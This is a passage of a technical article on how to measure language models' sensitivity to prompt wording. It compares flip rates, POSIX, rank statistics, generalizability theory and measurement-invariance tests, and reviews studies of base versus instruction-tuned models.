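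This measure can detect an effect of wording that a flip rate misses, because the probability of a response can change while the response itself stays the same. But dividing by response length can hide a change that matters. If rewording makes one decisive word of a 30-token response 20 times less likely and leaves the rest alone, the log ratio divided by length is only 0.10. The calculation also needs the probabilities of given responses, so it won't work on a model that returns only text. With 21 wordings, it requires 420 ratios per question.

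In this example, a base model and a tuned model answer the same question with a single token, A or B. The correct answer is A, and the program always picks the more likely answer.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, wording 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Probability of A, wording 2 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Answers chosen | A, then B | A, then B |
| Flips | 1 | 1 |
| ProSA score | 1 | 1 |
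| Shift in the probability of A | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| POSIX | 0.30 | 4.24 |

In the base model, the probability of A falls from 0.60 after the first wording to 0.45 after the second, which gives a log ratio of 0.29. The probability of B rises from 0.40 to 0.55, which gives 0.32. The average is 0.30. The same calculation for the tuned model gives 3.90 and 4.58, with an average of 4.24.

The two models are equally unreliable for someone who asks the question once, because whether either model answers correctly depends on the wording. The flip rate and the ProSA score measure this dependence. POSIX measures how strongly the wording affects the probabilities of the answers, and this effect is far greater in the tuned model. Rewording the question moves the tuned model from near certainty of A to near certainty of B, while the base model stays close to undecided.

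If answers were sampled, even a count of flips would distinguish the models. Two answers sampled from different wordings would disagree 51% of the time in the base model and 97% of the time in the tuned model. But the noise floor, which is how often two answers to the same wording disagree, would be nearly 50% in the base model and 2% to 4% in the tuned model, so nearly all the base model's disagreements would be noise.

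### Which model comes out ahead

People who choose between models may care less about the scores than about the order. Several studies therefore check whether a different wording would change the ranking. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, use Kendall's $W$, a statistic originally meant for judges who rank the same set of objects. Here the wordings are the judges and the models are the objects. For $n$ models, it can be written as

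$$W=\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar r_i-\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2$$

where $\bar r_i$ is model $i$'s average rank over all wordings and $(n+1)/2$ is the middle rank. If every wording gives the same order, $W$ is 1, and it approaches 0 as the orders stop agreeing. Suppose that two wordings rank three models 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2. The average ranks are 1, 2.5 and 2.5, and $W$ is 0.75.

*Flaw or Artifact?* instead averages Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of wordings. With $m$ wordings and no ties, this average equals $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, or 0.5 in the same example, so the two statistics give the same information on different scales.

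Mizrahi and colleagues found values of $W$ from 0.27, on a task that asks for a word without a particular letter, to 0.91, on a set of logic puzzles. So on some tasks the ranking of models depended mostly on the instruction. Sclar and colleagues found that when either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 led the other by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse the lead by at least as much.

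Ranking stability is a poor guide to how sensitive any one model is. If a new wording lowered every model's score by 20 points, $W$ would still be 1. If two models were almost tied, a change on a single question could swap their ranks. $W$ also describes a group of models, so a researcher can't calculate it separately for a tuned model and its base model and compare the two. Mizrahi and colleagues tested only tuned models in their main experiment, so their results don't show whether tuning made rankings more stable.

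### Separating wordings, questions and luck

All these measures mix several sources of variation. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, separates them. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains it with a writing test in which several raters mark each student's essays on several topics. Marks vary because some students write better, some topics are harder, some raters are stricter, and particular students happen to do well on particular topics.

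For a language model, the same idea gives

$$Y_{ivr}=\mu+a_i+b_v+c_{iv}+e_{ivr}$$

where $Y_{ivr}$ is the score on question $i$, in wording $v$, on run $r$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The other terms are:

- $a_i$, how much easier or harder than average the question is
- $b_v$, how much the wording helps or hurts across all questions
- $c_{iv}$, the *interaction*, or how much the wording helps or hurts on this question in particular
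- $e_{ivr}$, the difference between repeated runs of an identical prompt

Each term has its own variance, called a *variance component*. If a researcher asks $N$ questions in each of $V$ wordings and runs each prompt $R$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{NV}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{NVR}$$

Brennan's rule is to divide each component by the number of conditions it averages over. The wording term is not divided by $N$, the number of questions, because all the questions share the same wordings. An instruction that lowers the model's average by three points does so whether the test has 100 questions or 100,000.

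Suppose the standard deviations are 0.40 for questions, 0.03 for wordings, 0.20 for the interaction and 0.20 for runs, and a researcher can make 10,000 calls to the model. Asking 10,000 different questions in one wording gives a standard error of 3.0 points, while asking 1,000 questions in ten wordings each gives 1.6 points. A researcher who used only one wording would not notice the larger error, because the variation between questions alone would suggest a standard error of 0.5 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) confirms in simulations that margins of error that leave out sources of variation such as wording become less trustworthy as questions are added.

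Comparing two models on the same wordings cancels out any effect of wording that they share. Any effect that differs between the models remains, and asking more questions doesn't reduce it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the equivalent result for benchmarks on which one language model grades others. If a grader favours a particular system, only more graders will average that out. Comparing a base model with its tuned version likewise requires many wordings as well as many questions.

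As with the split ballot, extra runs help least, because they reduce only the last term of the formula. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that on a coding benchmark, differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in single-run scores, depending on the model, so even unlimited reruns could remove at most 5% to 41% of it. Rerunning one prompt also provides no information about the effect of wording. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) warns against using agreement between repeated samples of one prompt as a substitute for a test with varied phrasings.

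Some reruns are necessary when answers are random. With one run per prompt, the interaction and the run-to-run noise merge into a single residual. In *Generalizability Theory in R*, Huebner and Lucht (2019) explain this for the simplest design. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs for this reason. Even always taking the most likely token doesn't guarantee identical runs. Messing cites tests at temperature zero in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

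The components also explain why the simpler measures disagree. The standard deviation across wordings mostly reflects $\sigma_b$, because the interaction averages out over many questions. For right-or-wrong answers, the expected ProSA score is

$$2(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2)$$

so it includes the interaction in full. With the standard deviations above, the scores for different wordings would typically differ from their average by about three points, which looks harmless. The ProSA score would be 0.16, with almost half of it due to the interaction and almost half to random runs. In the example where 20 answers improved and 20 got worse, $\sigma_b$ is zero and all the sensitivity is in the interaction.

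Reporting the components themselves is safer than reporting each one's share of the total, because ratios can be misleading. In Zhu's simulations of a model that made mistakes on 4.72% of its judgments, a standard reliability coefficient went from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the graded answers varied in quality. Tuning could cause a similar problem. If it raises accuracy from about 60% to 95%, the total variance of right-or-wrong answers falls from 0.24 to about 0.05. The share of an unchanged wording component of 0.0009 would then grow from 0.4% to 1.9%.

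### When tuning changes accuracy or confidence

A tuned model usually differs from its base model in both accuracy and confidence, and both differences affect the measures of sensitivity.

Any question on which the answer flips must be wrong in at least one of the wordings, assuming it has a single right answer. If a model is 95% accurate with each of two wordings, it can therefore flip on at most 10% of the questions. The ProSA score has a similar ceiling. With $V$ wordings and average accuracy $\bar A$, it cannot exceed

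$$\frac{V}{V-1}\,2\bar A(1-\bar A)$$

Zhuo and colleagues used 12 wordings and generally regard a score below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness. Any model with an average accuracy above about 95% meets that standard automatically. On the easier tasks, scores fell almost linearly as accuracy rose, and some of that pattern must result from how the score is calculated.

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, found a similar link using the *variation ratio*, the share of answers that differ from the most common one. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.88 when they sampled the answers and −0.55 when the model always took the most likely token. Their edits replaced parts of the input and did not always keep its meaning, so the figures don't isolate the effect of rewording. They fit the idea that sampling noise exaggerates the sensitivity of a model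 with low confidence in its answers.

Fewer flips after tuning benefit users, but they don't show that the model has become less responsive to wording, because learning the subject matter would also reduce flips. Huang and Zhang found that pushback from a user had several times more effect on questions where the model was close to undecided. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) likewise found that a medical model was less certain on the questions where paraphrasing changed its answer. Saturation, where the model is already nearly certain of its answer, can therefore reduce flips even if wording influences the model as strongly as before.

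Low accuracy can also make a model look stable. A base model that can't do a task may score about 25% on four-option questions in every wording, with a spread close to zero. If tuning teaches it to do the task better in some wordings than in others, the spread will rise, even though most people would prefer the tuned model.

A change in confidence can raise or lower POSIX even when the model's preferred answer to each wording stays the same. Suppose tuning only multiplies the gap between the scores for A and B by ten, which is the same as dividing the temperature by ten. If the probability of A was 0.60 under one wording and 0.45 under another, it becomes 0.98 and 0.12, and POSIX rises from 0.30 to 3.03. If the model preferred A under both wordings, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, these become 0.999999 and 0.98, and POSIX falls from 0.29 to 0.02.

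The total therefore depends on how many answers were already flipping. The higher index that Chatterjee and colleagues found for Llama 2's chat version on paraphrased open-ended requests could mean that more responses changed, or that similar changes came with more confidence. In this example, a flip rate under deterministic decoding would not change, so it is useful to report alongside POSIX.

Each measure suits a different question, and a comparison between a base model and its tuned version needs a different precaution for each:

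| Question | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How far could a different wording move the overall score? | Performance spread | Use the same number of wordings for both models, and check that neither is guessing |
| How much does the overall score typically vary? | Standard deviation, or the wording component | Check that neither model is guessing |
| How often will a user get a different answer? | Flip rate | Decode deterministically, check for leftover noise with reruns, and report accuracy beside it |
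| How often does the wording decide whether the answer is right? | ProSA score | Compare it with the ceiling that accuracy imposes |
| Could a different wording change which model wins? | Kendall's $W$ or average rank correlation | Check whether the models are nearly tied |
| How strongly does the wording shift the model's probabilities? | POSIX | Report it separately for answers that flip and answers that don't |

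## Testing whether two wordings measure the same thing

Flip rates and accuracy gaps measure the answers themselves. Psychologists usually use questionnaire answers to estimate something they can't observe directly, such as how extraverted a person is. A new wording can shift the scores of respondents who haven't changed. It can also make the scores track the trait less closely without changing the average. A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if it relates to the underlying trait in the same way across groups or versions. Psychologists test for this before comparing countries or age groups. The same test can be used to compare two wordings, or a base model and its tuned version.

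### Answer, trait and error

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard model for an item, meaning one question or statement in a questionnaire:

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the answer to item $i$ and $\xi$ is the respondent's trait. The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, which usually stands for the average respondent. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the answer. Suppose "I enjoy parties" has an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8 on a five-point scale. The expected answer is 3.0 for the average respondent and 3.8 for someone one unit more extraverted.

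Researchers cannot observe $\xi$ directly, so they estimate the loadings from how answers vary together. If the trait has a variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the covariance between two items is the product of their loadings. For example, covariances of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30 among three items imply loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The method therefore needs several items about the same trait and respondents who differ from one another.

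Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines invariance as

$$F(x\mid w,v)=F(x\mid w)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the answers $x$, $w$ is the trait and $v$ is the group. Once you know a respondent's trait, knowing the group tells you nothing more about the answers. The groups may still differ in the trait itself. If the groups are two wordings, the definition requires equally extraverted respondents to have the same chance of giving each answer under both.

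Researchers usually test this in steps:

- *Configural invariance*: the same items depend on the same traits in both groups, though perhaps to different degrees.
- *Metric invariance*: the loadings are also equal, so a one-unit difference in the trait moves the answer by the same amount in both groups.
- *Scalar invariance*: the intercepts are equal too, so respondents with the same trait give the same answer on average.

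A stricter level adds equal error variances.

Suppose that two wordings of the party item both have a loading of 0.8, but their intercepts are 3.0 and 3.4:

| Respondent's trait | Expected answer, wording 1 | Expected answer, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Metric invariance holds, but scalar invariance fails. A researcher who gave one wording to each of two identical groups would find means 0.4 apart. Dividing that gap by the loading, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the second group is half a unit more extraverted. A split ballot produces nearly identical groups, so the gap between their means estimates the difference in intercepts.

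However, comparing average answers in a split ballot can miss a difference in loadings. If both intercepts are 3.0 but the second wording has a loading of 0.4, the average answer is 3.0 either way. Extraverts at +1 would drop from 3.8 to 3.4 and introverts at −1 would rise from 2.2 to 2.6, so the second wording would separate the two groups by half as much.

### How much worse does the fit get?

Multi-group factor analysis fits the model to both groups at once, then refits it with more parameters held equal across the groups each time. The first version leaves the loadings and intercepts free, the second makes the loadings equal, and the third makes the intercepts equal as well. Because these versions are *nested* (each is a special case of the one before), adding constraints can't improve the fit, so the researcher looks at how much worse it gets.

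The basic measure of misfit is $\chi^2$, which grows with the distance between the means and covariances that the model predicts and those in the data. If the added constraints are true, $\chi^2$ should rise by about one for each of them. With a large sample, though, even a trivial difference between the groups produces a significant rise. Researchers therefore also use the comparative fit index,

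$$\mathrm{CFI}=1-\frac{\chi^2-df}{\chi^2_0-df_0}$$

where $df$ is the number of observed means and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters, and the subscript 0 marks a model in which the items are unrelated. A CFI of 1 is the best possible. A second index, the RMSEA, measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower values are better.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to compare real people with simulated ones. In one study, 331 people had rated their own computer skills on 25 items. GPT-4o-mini then answered the same items in the role of 331 people with the same ages and genders. It answered as each person under three differently worded prompts, and Cipriani and colleagues averaged the three answers to each item. The factor model had six traits.

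| Level | Held equal across groups | CFI | Change in CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Pattern only | 0.953 | | 0.084 |
| Metric | Loadings | 0.937 | −0.016 | 0.096 |
| Scalar | Loadings and intercepts | 0.906 | −0.031 | 0.115 |
| Residual | Error variances as well | 0.819 | −0.087 | 0.156 |

They accepted a level of invariance if CFI fell by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA rose by no more than 0.015. Metric invariance met the RMSEA criterion but not the CFI criterion, which they count as partial support. Scalar invariance met neither, so a difference in mean scores between the real and simulated people could come from the questionnaire rather than from their views of their own skills.

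Their abstract describes configural and metric invariance as consistent across four studies. That seems generous, because even the configural model fitted badly in another of the studies, about awareness of climate change. They do report scalar invariance for two new scales they developed from simulated answers.

These cut-offs are rules of thumb. A common standard for the fit of a single model is a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06. The configural model in the table meets the CFI standard but not the RMSEA standard.

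### Base and tuned versions as the groups

Suppose a researcher gives a personality questionnaire to a base model and its tuned version, and the mean answer to "I enjoy parties" rises from 3.0 to 3.4. If the loading is the same in both, the difference is

$$\bar X_i^{\text{tuned}}-\bar X_i^{\text{base}}=(\alpha_i^{\text{tuned}}-\alpha_i^{\text{base}})+\lambda_i(\kappa^{\text{tuned}}-\kappa^{\text{base}})$$

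where $\kappa$ is the average trait in each group. With a loading of 0.8, tuning might have raised extraversion by 0.5, or it might have made the model readier to agree with anything. Scalar invariance sets the first bracket to zero. Without it, the researcher can't attribute the rise to the trait.

A reversed item helps distinguish these explanations. If "I prefer to be alone" has a loading of −0.8, a rise in extraversion would lower its mean by 0.4, while a readiness to agree would raise it. But adding more items cannot distinguish a change in the trait from intercepts that all shift in proportion to their loadings, because both predict the same answers. Tuning could produce such a shift if it taught a model to describe itself as sociable without changing how it behaves, and only evidence from outside the questionnaire could reveal this.

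Comparing wording effects before and after tuning is less demanding. If two wordings have equal loadings within a model, the trait cancels out of the gap between them. A researcher could then compare a gap of 0.4 in the base model with a gap of 0.1 in the tuned one without first showing that the two models have the same intercepts. A full test would use four groups, one for each combination of model and wording, and would show whether tuning brings the wordings' intercepts, their loadings, or both closer together.

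*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats differences between prompt variants or model versions as a matter of reliability, and reserves invariance tests for comparing groups. That is reasonable if a researcher only wants to know whether scores are stable, but the workflow also requires invariance when the researcher interprets a difference in means as a difference in the trait. Wu, Li and Zumbo include interventions, and the same respondents at different times, among the groups to which invariance applies. Instruction tuning is an intervention, so a claim that it made a model more agreeable needs an invariance test.

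### Questions with right answers

The linear model suits five-point scales better than answers that are simply right or wrong. For those, researchers use *item response models*, such as

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the respondent's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$, which plays the part of a loading, is how sharply the item separates strong respondents from weak ones. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, treat the two kinds of model as alternative ways to test invariance. If $a_i$ or $b_i$ differs between groups, the item shows *differential item functioning*.

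This model can separate the effect of a wording from the effect of ability. Suppose $a_i$ is 1 and a rewording raises an item's difficulty from 0 to 1. A base model with an ability of 0 would fall from 50% to 27% correct, and a tuned model with an ability of 3 would fall from 95% to 88%. The tuned model looks less sensitive to wording because it drops 7 points instead of 23, but the rewording made the item harder by the same amount for both models. If tuning had weakened the effect of the wording, the item's difficulty would have risen by less than 1 for the tuned model.

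*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses such models to compare language versions of two benchmarks. On average, 48.3% of the tested items in MGSM, a set of school math problems, and 31.8% of those in MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For these items, the chance of a right answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. Translation changes an item much more than paraphrasing does, so these rates don't estimate the effect of ordinary rewording. Researchers could, however, apply the same analysis to paraphrases.

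### What tests on models have found

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2. The questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and open-mindedness. To make the answers vary, they began the prompts with one of 100 short descriptions of a person, or *personas*. They then fitted three versions of the factor model, with these CFI values when the model answered all the items in one conversation:

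| Respondents | One factor for each trait | Three sub-traits for each trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

No value reaches the 0.95 cut-off, even for people, so missing it doesn't show that models differ from people. In the first column, the fit is about as good for GPT-4 as for people. The second column shows a clearer difference, because dividing each trait into sub-traits improves the fit for people and makes it much worse for GPT-4. The human figure in the last column comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brought the human data to an acceptable fit or close to it, but the calculation did not converge for any model.

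Cronbach's alpha, the usual check of reliability, would not have revealed the problem. It rises when items vary together, and for Llama 2 it was 0.94, well above the 0.7 that researchers commonly accept. Because the basic factor model fitted so badly, Sühr and colleagues could not go on to a multi-group test of whether loadings or intercepts were equal. Their conclusion that the questionnaire is not invariant between people and models therefore rests on the poor fit of the basic model.

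*Position* compares how strongly one item, about being inventive, loads on open-mindedness in people and in GPT-4. The loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the loadings are standardised, so they depend on how much the trait varies within each group. If the item had the same raw loading and error variance in both groups, but open-mindedness varied only 12% as much between GPT-4's runs as between people, GPT-4's standardised loading would still be 0.25. A multi-group test avoids this problem by comparing raw loadings.

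A much larger audit from August 2026 covers newer models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had survey data from 263 Lithuanian employees on 68 items about their work. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, job and education, and asked the models to answer as each person would. They compared the loadings with those of the real employees using Tucker's congruence coefficient,

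$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\lambda'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\,\sum_i\lambda_i'^2}}$$

which is 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. To see how high $\varphi$ would be by chance, they shuffled the item labels 500 times and recalculated it.

| Questionnaire | Average $\varphi$ | Average by chance | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
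| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

The first row excludes seven models for which the factor analysis gave no usable solution on work performance. The engagement questionnaire has the highest $\varphi$, but the performance questionnaire provides much stronger evidence of a shared structure because its chance level is so low.

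Even a $\varphi$ of 1 would not establish metric invariance, since halving every loading leaves $\varphi$ unchanged. It also ignores the intercepts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried the test based on changes in CFI, but dropped it because the factor models did not converge reliably. When models answered for the same 30 people in Lithuanian and in English, item means differed by an average of 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 between repeated runs in one language, which resembles a shift in intercepts.

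Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, address rewording more directly. They tested 13 small tuned models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a Big Five questionnaire and one about darker traits such as narcissism. They wrote or collected five equivalent versions each of the persona's description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options. Combining these gives $5^4=625$ prompts per item, and they repeated the whole set for five personas.

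They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the answers moved. This is the average number of scale points by which probability has to shift to turn one distribution of answers into another. On the Big Five questionnaire, answers to two equivalent prompts differed by 0.50 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. Changing the task instruction or the answer symbols generally moved the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the persona did.

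Schwager and colleagues then compared the variation due to wording with the variation due to the persona, the only thing that should change the answers. Even in models with 14 billion parameters, wording accounted for more than half of the explained variation on some items. But this share depends on the choice of personas. They acknowledge that their five persona descriptions may contain little about the traits being measured, and more contrasting personas would have made wording look less important.

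Their analysis divides up the variation in answers without estimating a trait, so it doesn't test invariance. A rewording that raised every persona's answer by half a point would add to the share of variation due to wording. A rewording that pulled the personas' answers closer together without changing their average would mostly count as unexplained variation. In an invariance test, the first would appear as a change in intercepts and the second as a change in loadings.

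Two studies of translated questionnaires also don't run a full test. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a set of 62 political statements, in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to another language reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models. Paraphrasing the statements changed the size of some language effects and the direction of a few. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares answers in Chinese and English item by item, but explicitly does not interpret the differences as differential item functioning, because the analysis doesn't adjust for a trait.

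No published study appears to test invariance across rewordings in a base model and its tuned version. Cipriani and colleagues could have tested it within one tuned model by comparing their three prompt wordings, but they analysed only the averaged answers.

### Can one model stand in for a population?

A loading describes how answers to an item vary with a trait across respondents. A single model doesn't provide that variation. When Sühr and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas, each model answered most items the same way every time, even at a temperature of 1. Researchers therefore have to create the variation, and it may have nothing to do with personality.

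Repeated runs are the weakest substitute. If a model answers each item in a fresh conversation with a fixed prompt, the random draws for different items are independent. The items then have no true covariance, so there is no common factor to find. In the GPT-4 example from *Position*, earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, so any common factor could just reflect the model's consistency with its earlier answers.

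Personas make answers vary together, but the researcher supplies the differences between them. The loadings then describe how the model connects a description of a person with answers to a questionnaire. For instance, if a model portrays managers as enthusiastic about everything, several distinct traits could merge into one. This is a serious objection to treating the results as the model's own personality. It matters much less when the purpose is to simulate survey respondents, as in the audit of 37 models, because the personas are then the population of interest.

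Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, but argue that a researcher who does so has to accept the result when the test fails. This is a sound objection to interpreting average scores from personas as measurements of a human trait. Passing the test wouldn't justify that interpretation, though, because it would show only that the model's answers are related to one another as people's are, and a model could learn that pattern from text about people.

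Another reply is to use many models as respondents. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras weighted the data so that each model counted once, making the sample size 25 despite more than 258,000 answers.

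When Contreras split the runs in half, the same five factors appeared consistently, with congruence of at least 0.957, but the strict factor model fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.53. Statements to agree with and short scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. A scenario changes more than the wording, but two forms that rank the same models so differently are unlikely to measure the same thing.

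Contreras also had people rate the models' behaviour, and these ratings correlated with the models' descriptions of themselves at only 0.09 on average. So although using many models answers the objection about population, it doesn't show that the questionnaire measures how the models behave.

Testing the effect of tuning in this way would require many pairs of base and tuned models. *Position* notes that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them descend from a few base models, so the number of independent cases is far smaller. Giving the same personas to one base model and its tuned version would require only two models. But the base model may make little use of a persona because it has not been trained to follow instructions. Its loadings would then be lower than the tuned model's, metric invariance would fail, and the mean trait scores would not be comparable. The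 researcher could still measure how much each model's answers change between wordings, since that comparison doesn't require a trait.

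## Survey wording experiments on base and tuned models

Tjuatja and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same pairs of survey questions. Changes that bias people's answers affected the tuned models' answers less than the base models' on average, but typos that people tolerate affected the tuned models' answers more. Their detailed results and example questions give several reasons to doubt that the first result means tuning reduces wording sensitivity.

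### Five biases and three kinds of typo

Of the 2,578 pairs, 739 make a change that is known to bias people:

| Change to the question | Pairs | What people tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two views becomes "Wouldn't you agree ...?" | 176 | Agree |
| "Forbidden" replaces "not allowed" | 40 | Refuse to allow things that they would not forbid |
| The answer options appear in reverse order | 271 | Favour options near the top of a written list |
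| A "don't know" option joins the list | 126 | Move to it from the middle option |
| The scale gains or loses a middle option | 126 | Stay near the middle when the middle option is missing |

The other 1,839 pairs add typos to the same original questions. One kind replaces letters at random ("in the next 30 yeans"), another swaps two letters inside each longer word, and the third scrambles all but the first and last letters of a word ("pvarite citziens"). Earlier research suggests that people cope with such errors, but Tjuatja and colleagues did not test their misspelled questions on people.

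The study tested nine models that were current in 2023. Six were base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The chat versions had both instruction tuning and preference training. The other three were Solar, which is an instruction-tuned version of the largest Llama 2, and two versions of GPT-3.5. The study excluded GPT-4 because it gave a valid answer in only about 21 of 50 attempts, often starting with "As a language model" instead.

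### Smaller shifts from bias, larger shifts from noise

These are the average shifts for the three Llama 2 pairs, in percentage points. A positive number means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's do, and italics mark shifts that could be due to chance (p above 0.05).

| Change | 7B base | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B chat | 70B base | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
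| "Wouldn't you agree" | 1.9 | *1.1* | −11.9 | *1.9* | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| Allow or forbid | −60.4 | *−7.1* | −55.1 | *−7.3* | −42.2 | *4.0* |
| Answer order | 24.9 | −9.8 | 45.8 | −9.3 | 5.1 | *−0.5* |
| "Don't know" | 4.3 | *−1.3* | 4.1 | *−0.2* | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Middle option | *1.1* | 20.1 | −3.5 | 21.3 | 12.2 | 26.5 |

The chat model's average shift is closer to zero in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Fourteen of the base models' shifts are statistically significant, compared with seven of the chat models'. The clear exception is the middle option, which moved every chat model much further than its base model. The largest chat model also shifted more towards agreeing than its base model did. No model reproduced all five human biases, but the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 came closest.

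Typos, by contrast, usually moved the chat models more than the base models. Tjuatja and colleagues compared the two in settings (each a combination of model size, question set and type of typo) where both moved significantly. They report that the chat model moved further in 21 of 27 such settings, and that its shifts were 68% larger on average. Their full results table has only 20 settings where both shifts are significant at the 0.05 level, but the chat model moved further in 17 of them, so the direction of the finding holds. In one of the larger differences, scrambling the allow/forbid questions moved the 13-billion-parameter base model by 5.7 points and its chat version by 23.5.

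None of those 20 settings involves the 70-billion-parameter pair. At that size, noise rarely changed either model's answers significantly, so the finding is based on the two smaller sizes.

The effect of instruction tuning alone is unclear. Compared with its base model, Solar shifted more towards agreeing (18.5 points against 7.3) but much less on allow/forbid (6.8 against −42.2). Tjuatja and colleagues saw no consistent pattern, so they focused on the chat models. As they point out, Solar and the chat models also learned from different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference training.

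### Averages that cancel out

Because these averages keep the sign of each shift, opposite changes can cancel out. The published p-values help to show when they did. A t-test divides the average shift by its standard error, so anyone who knows the average, the p-value and the number of questions can work out how much the shift varied between questions. For the "wouldn't you agree" rewording and the smallest pair of models, the calculation gives:

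| | 7B base | 7B chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| p-value | 0.021 | 0.647 |
| Implied standard error | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Implied standard deviation between questions | 11 | 33 |

With 50 answers to each form, random sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 10 points, so noise could account for most of the base model's 11 but not most of the chat model's 33. A standard deviation of 33 is about what you would see if the answer flipped completely on one question in nine and stayed the same on the rest. The rewording therefore changed the chat model's answers about three times as much as the base model's, even though the chat model's average shift was smaller.

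The 13-billion-parameter chat model has almost the same spread, 32 points. The calculation doesn't work for the two larger base models because their p-values round to zero. On the allow/forbid questions, the average shifts of the three chat models were between 4 and 7 points in size, but the standard deviation between questions was over 40 points for each model.

Nearly certain answers probably explain some of this pattern. When a rewording does change one, the shift can be close to 100 points, and a few such shifts in opposite directions mostly cancel out in the average. Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether models were easier to sway on questions they had originally answered with less certainty, and found no consistent relationship across the nine models.

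### A preference for the letter A

The biggest drop in the results is on allow/forbid, where the average shift fell from between 42 and 60 points in the base models to 7 or less in the chat models. But the base models' large shifts may have had little to do with the verbs. For each pair, the score was

$$\Delta=P(\text{B}\mid\text{original})-P(\text{A}\mid\text{reworded})$$

because answering B (No) to the original should mean the same as answering A (Yes) to the reworded question. Suppose that a model ignores the question and picks A with probability $a$. Then $\Delta=1-2a$, so a model that picks A 80% of the time scores −60 points, almost exactly the result for the smallest base model.

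In the two smaller base models, the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the allow/forbid shift was −0.74, so the shift tended to be larger on questions the models were more certain about. A preference for A would also produce this pattern, because the surer a model is of A, the closer its score gets to −100.

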